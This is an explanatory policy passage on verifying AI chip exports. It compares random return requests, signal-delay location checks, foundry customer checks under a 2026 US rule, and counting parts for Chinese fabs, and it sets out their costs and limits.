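Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways of checking exports of AI chips that governments could introduce within about a year. They rate tracing shipping documents as low in effectiveness because people can forge documents and hide behind other companies. Any scheme based on parts could have the same weakness, since it would depend heavily on such documents. The three methods they rate highly are on-site inspections, random return requests and location checks based on signal delay.

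Under a random return request, the owner must send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This should cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 processors, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. A fab could not return a working laser chamber as easily, since it would have to stop the scanner.

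In a delay check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip uses its key to sign the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method does not work while a chip is in a warehouse, and an attacker who controlled one of the servers could falsify the result.

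The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. But the bill would not help locate processors that Huawei designs and SMIC makes in China.

A US rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies at an earlier stage, when a foundry, or contract chipmaker, accepts a customer's design. It requires foreign foundries, chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. US rules already presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the exporter shows otherwise, and the new rule gives chip designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome that presumption. It also requires licences for advanced AI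 chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies that meet reporting requirements.

Foundries have records of masks and wafer orders, which parts suppliers lack. TSMC and Samsung have strong commercial reasons to cooperate with the United States, but SMIC does not.

| Question | Records of parts | Location checks on chips | Foundry checks |
|---|---|---|---|
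| How much could a fab produce? | A rough upper limit | Not covered | Known to the foundry |
| Which chips did it make? | Not covered | Not covered | Known to the foundry |
| Where are the chips now? | Not covered | Approximate location, once the chips are running | First customer only |
| Does it work for Huawei's Chinese-made processors? | Partly, while foreign companies supply the fabs | No | Only if SMIC cooperates |

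For chips from Nvidia and TSMC, location checks and foundry records are cheaper and more direct than counting parts. Counting parts is mainly useful for Chinese fabs, where neither of the other methods works without China's agreement. Governments could test it on laser chambers alone by asking Cymer and Gigaphoton to compare several years of sales with service records. The test would not need China's consent, and it would show whether the error rate is closer to 3 per cent or to the 0.1 per cent that inspectors would need.
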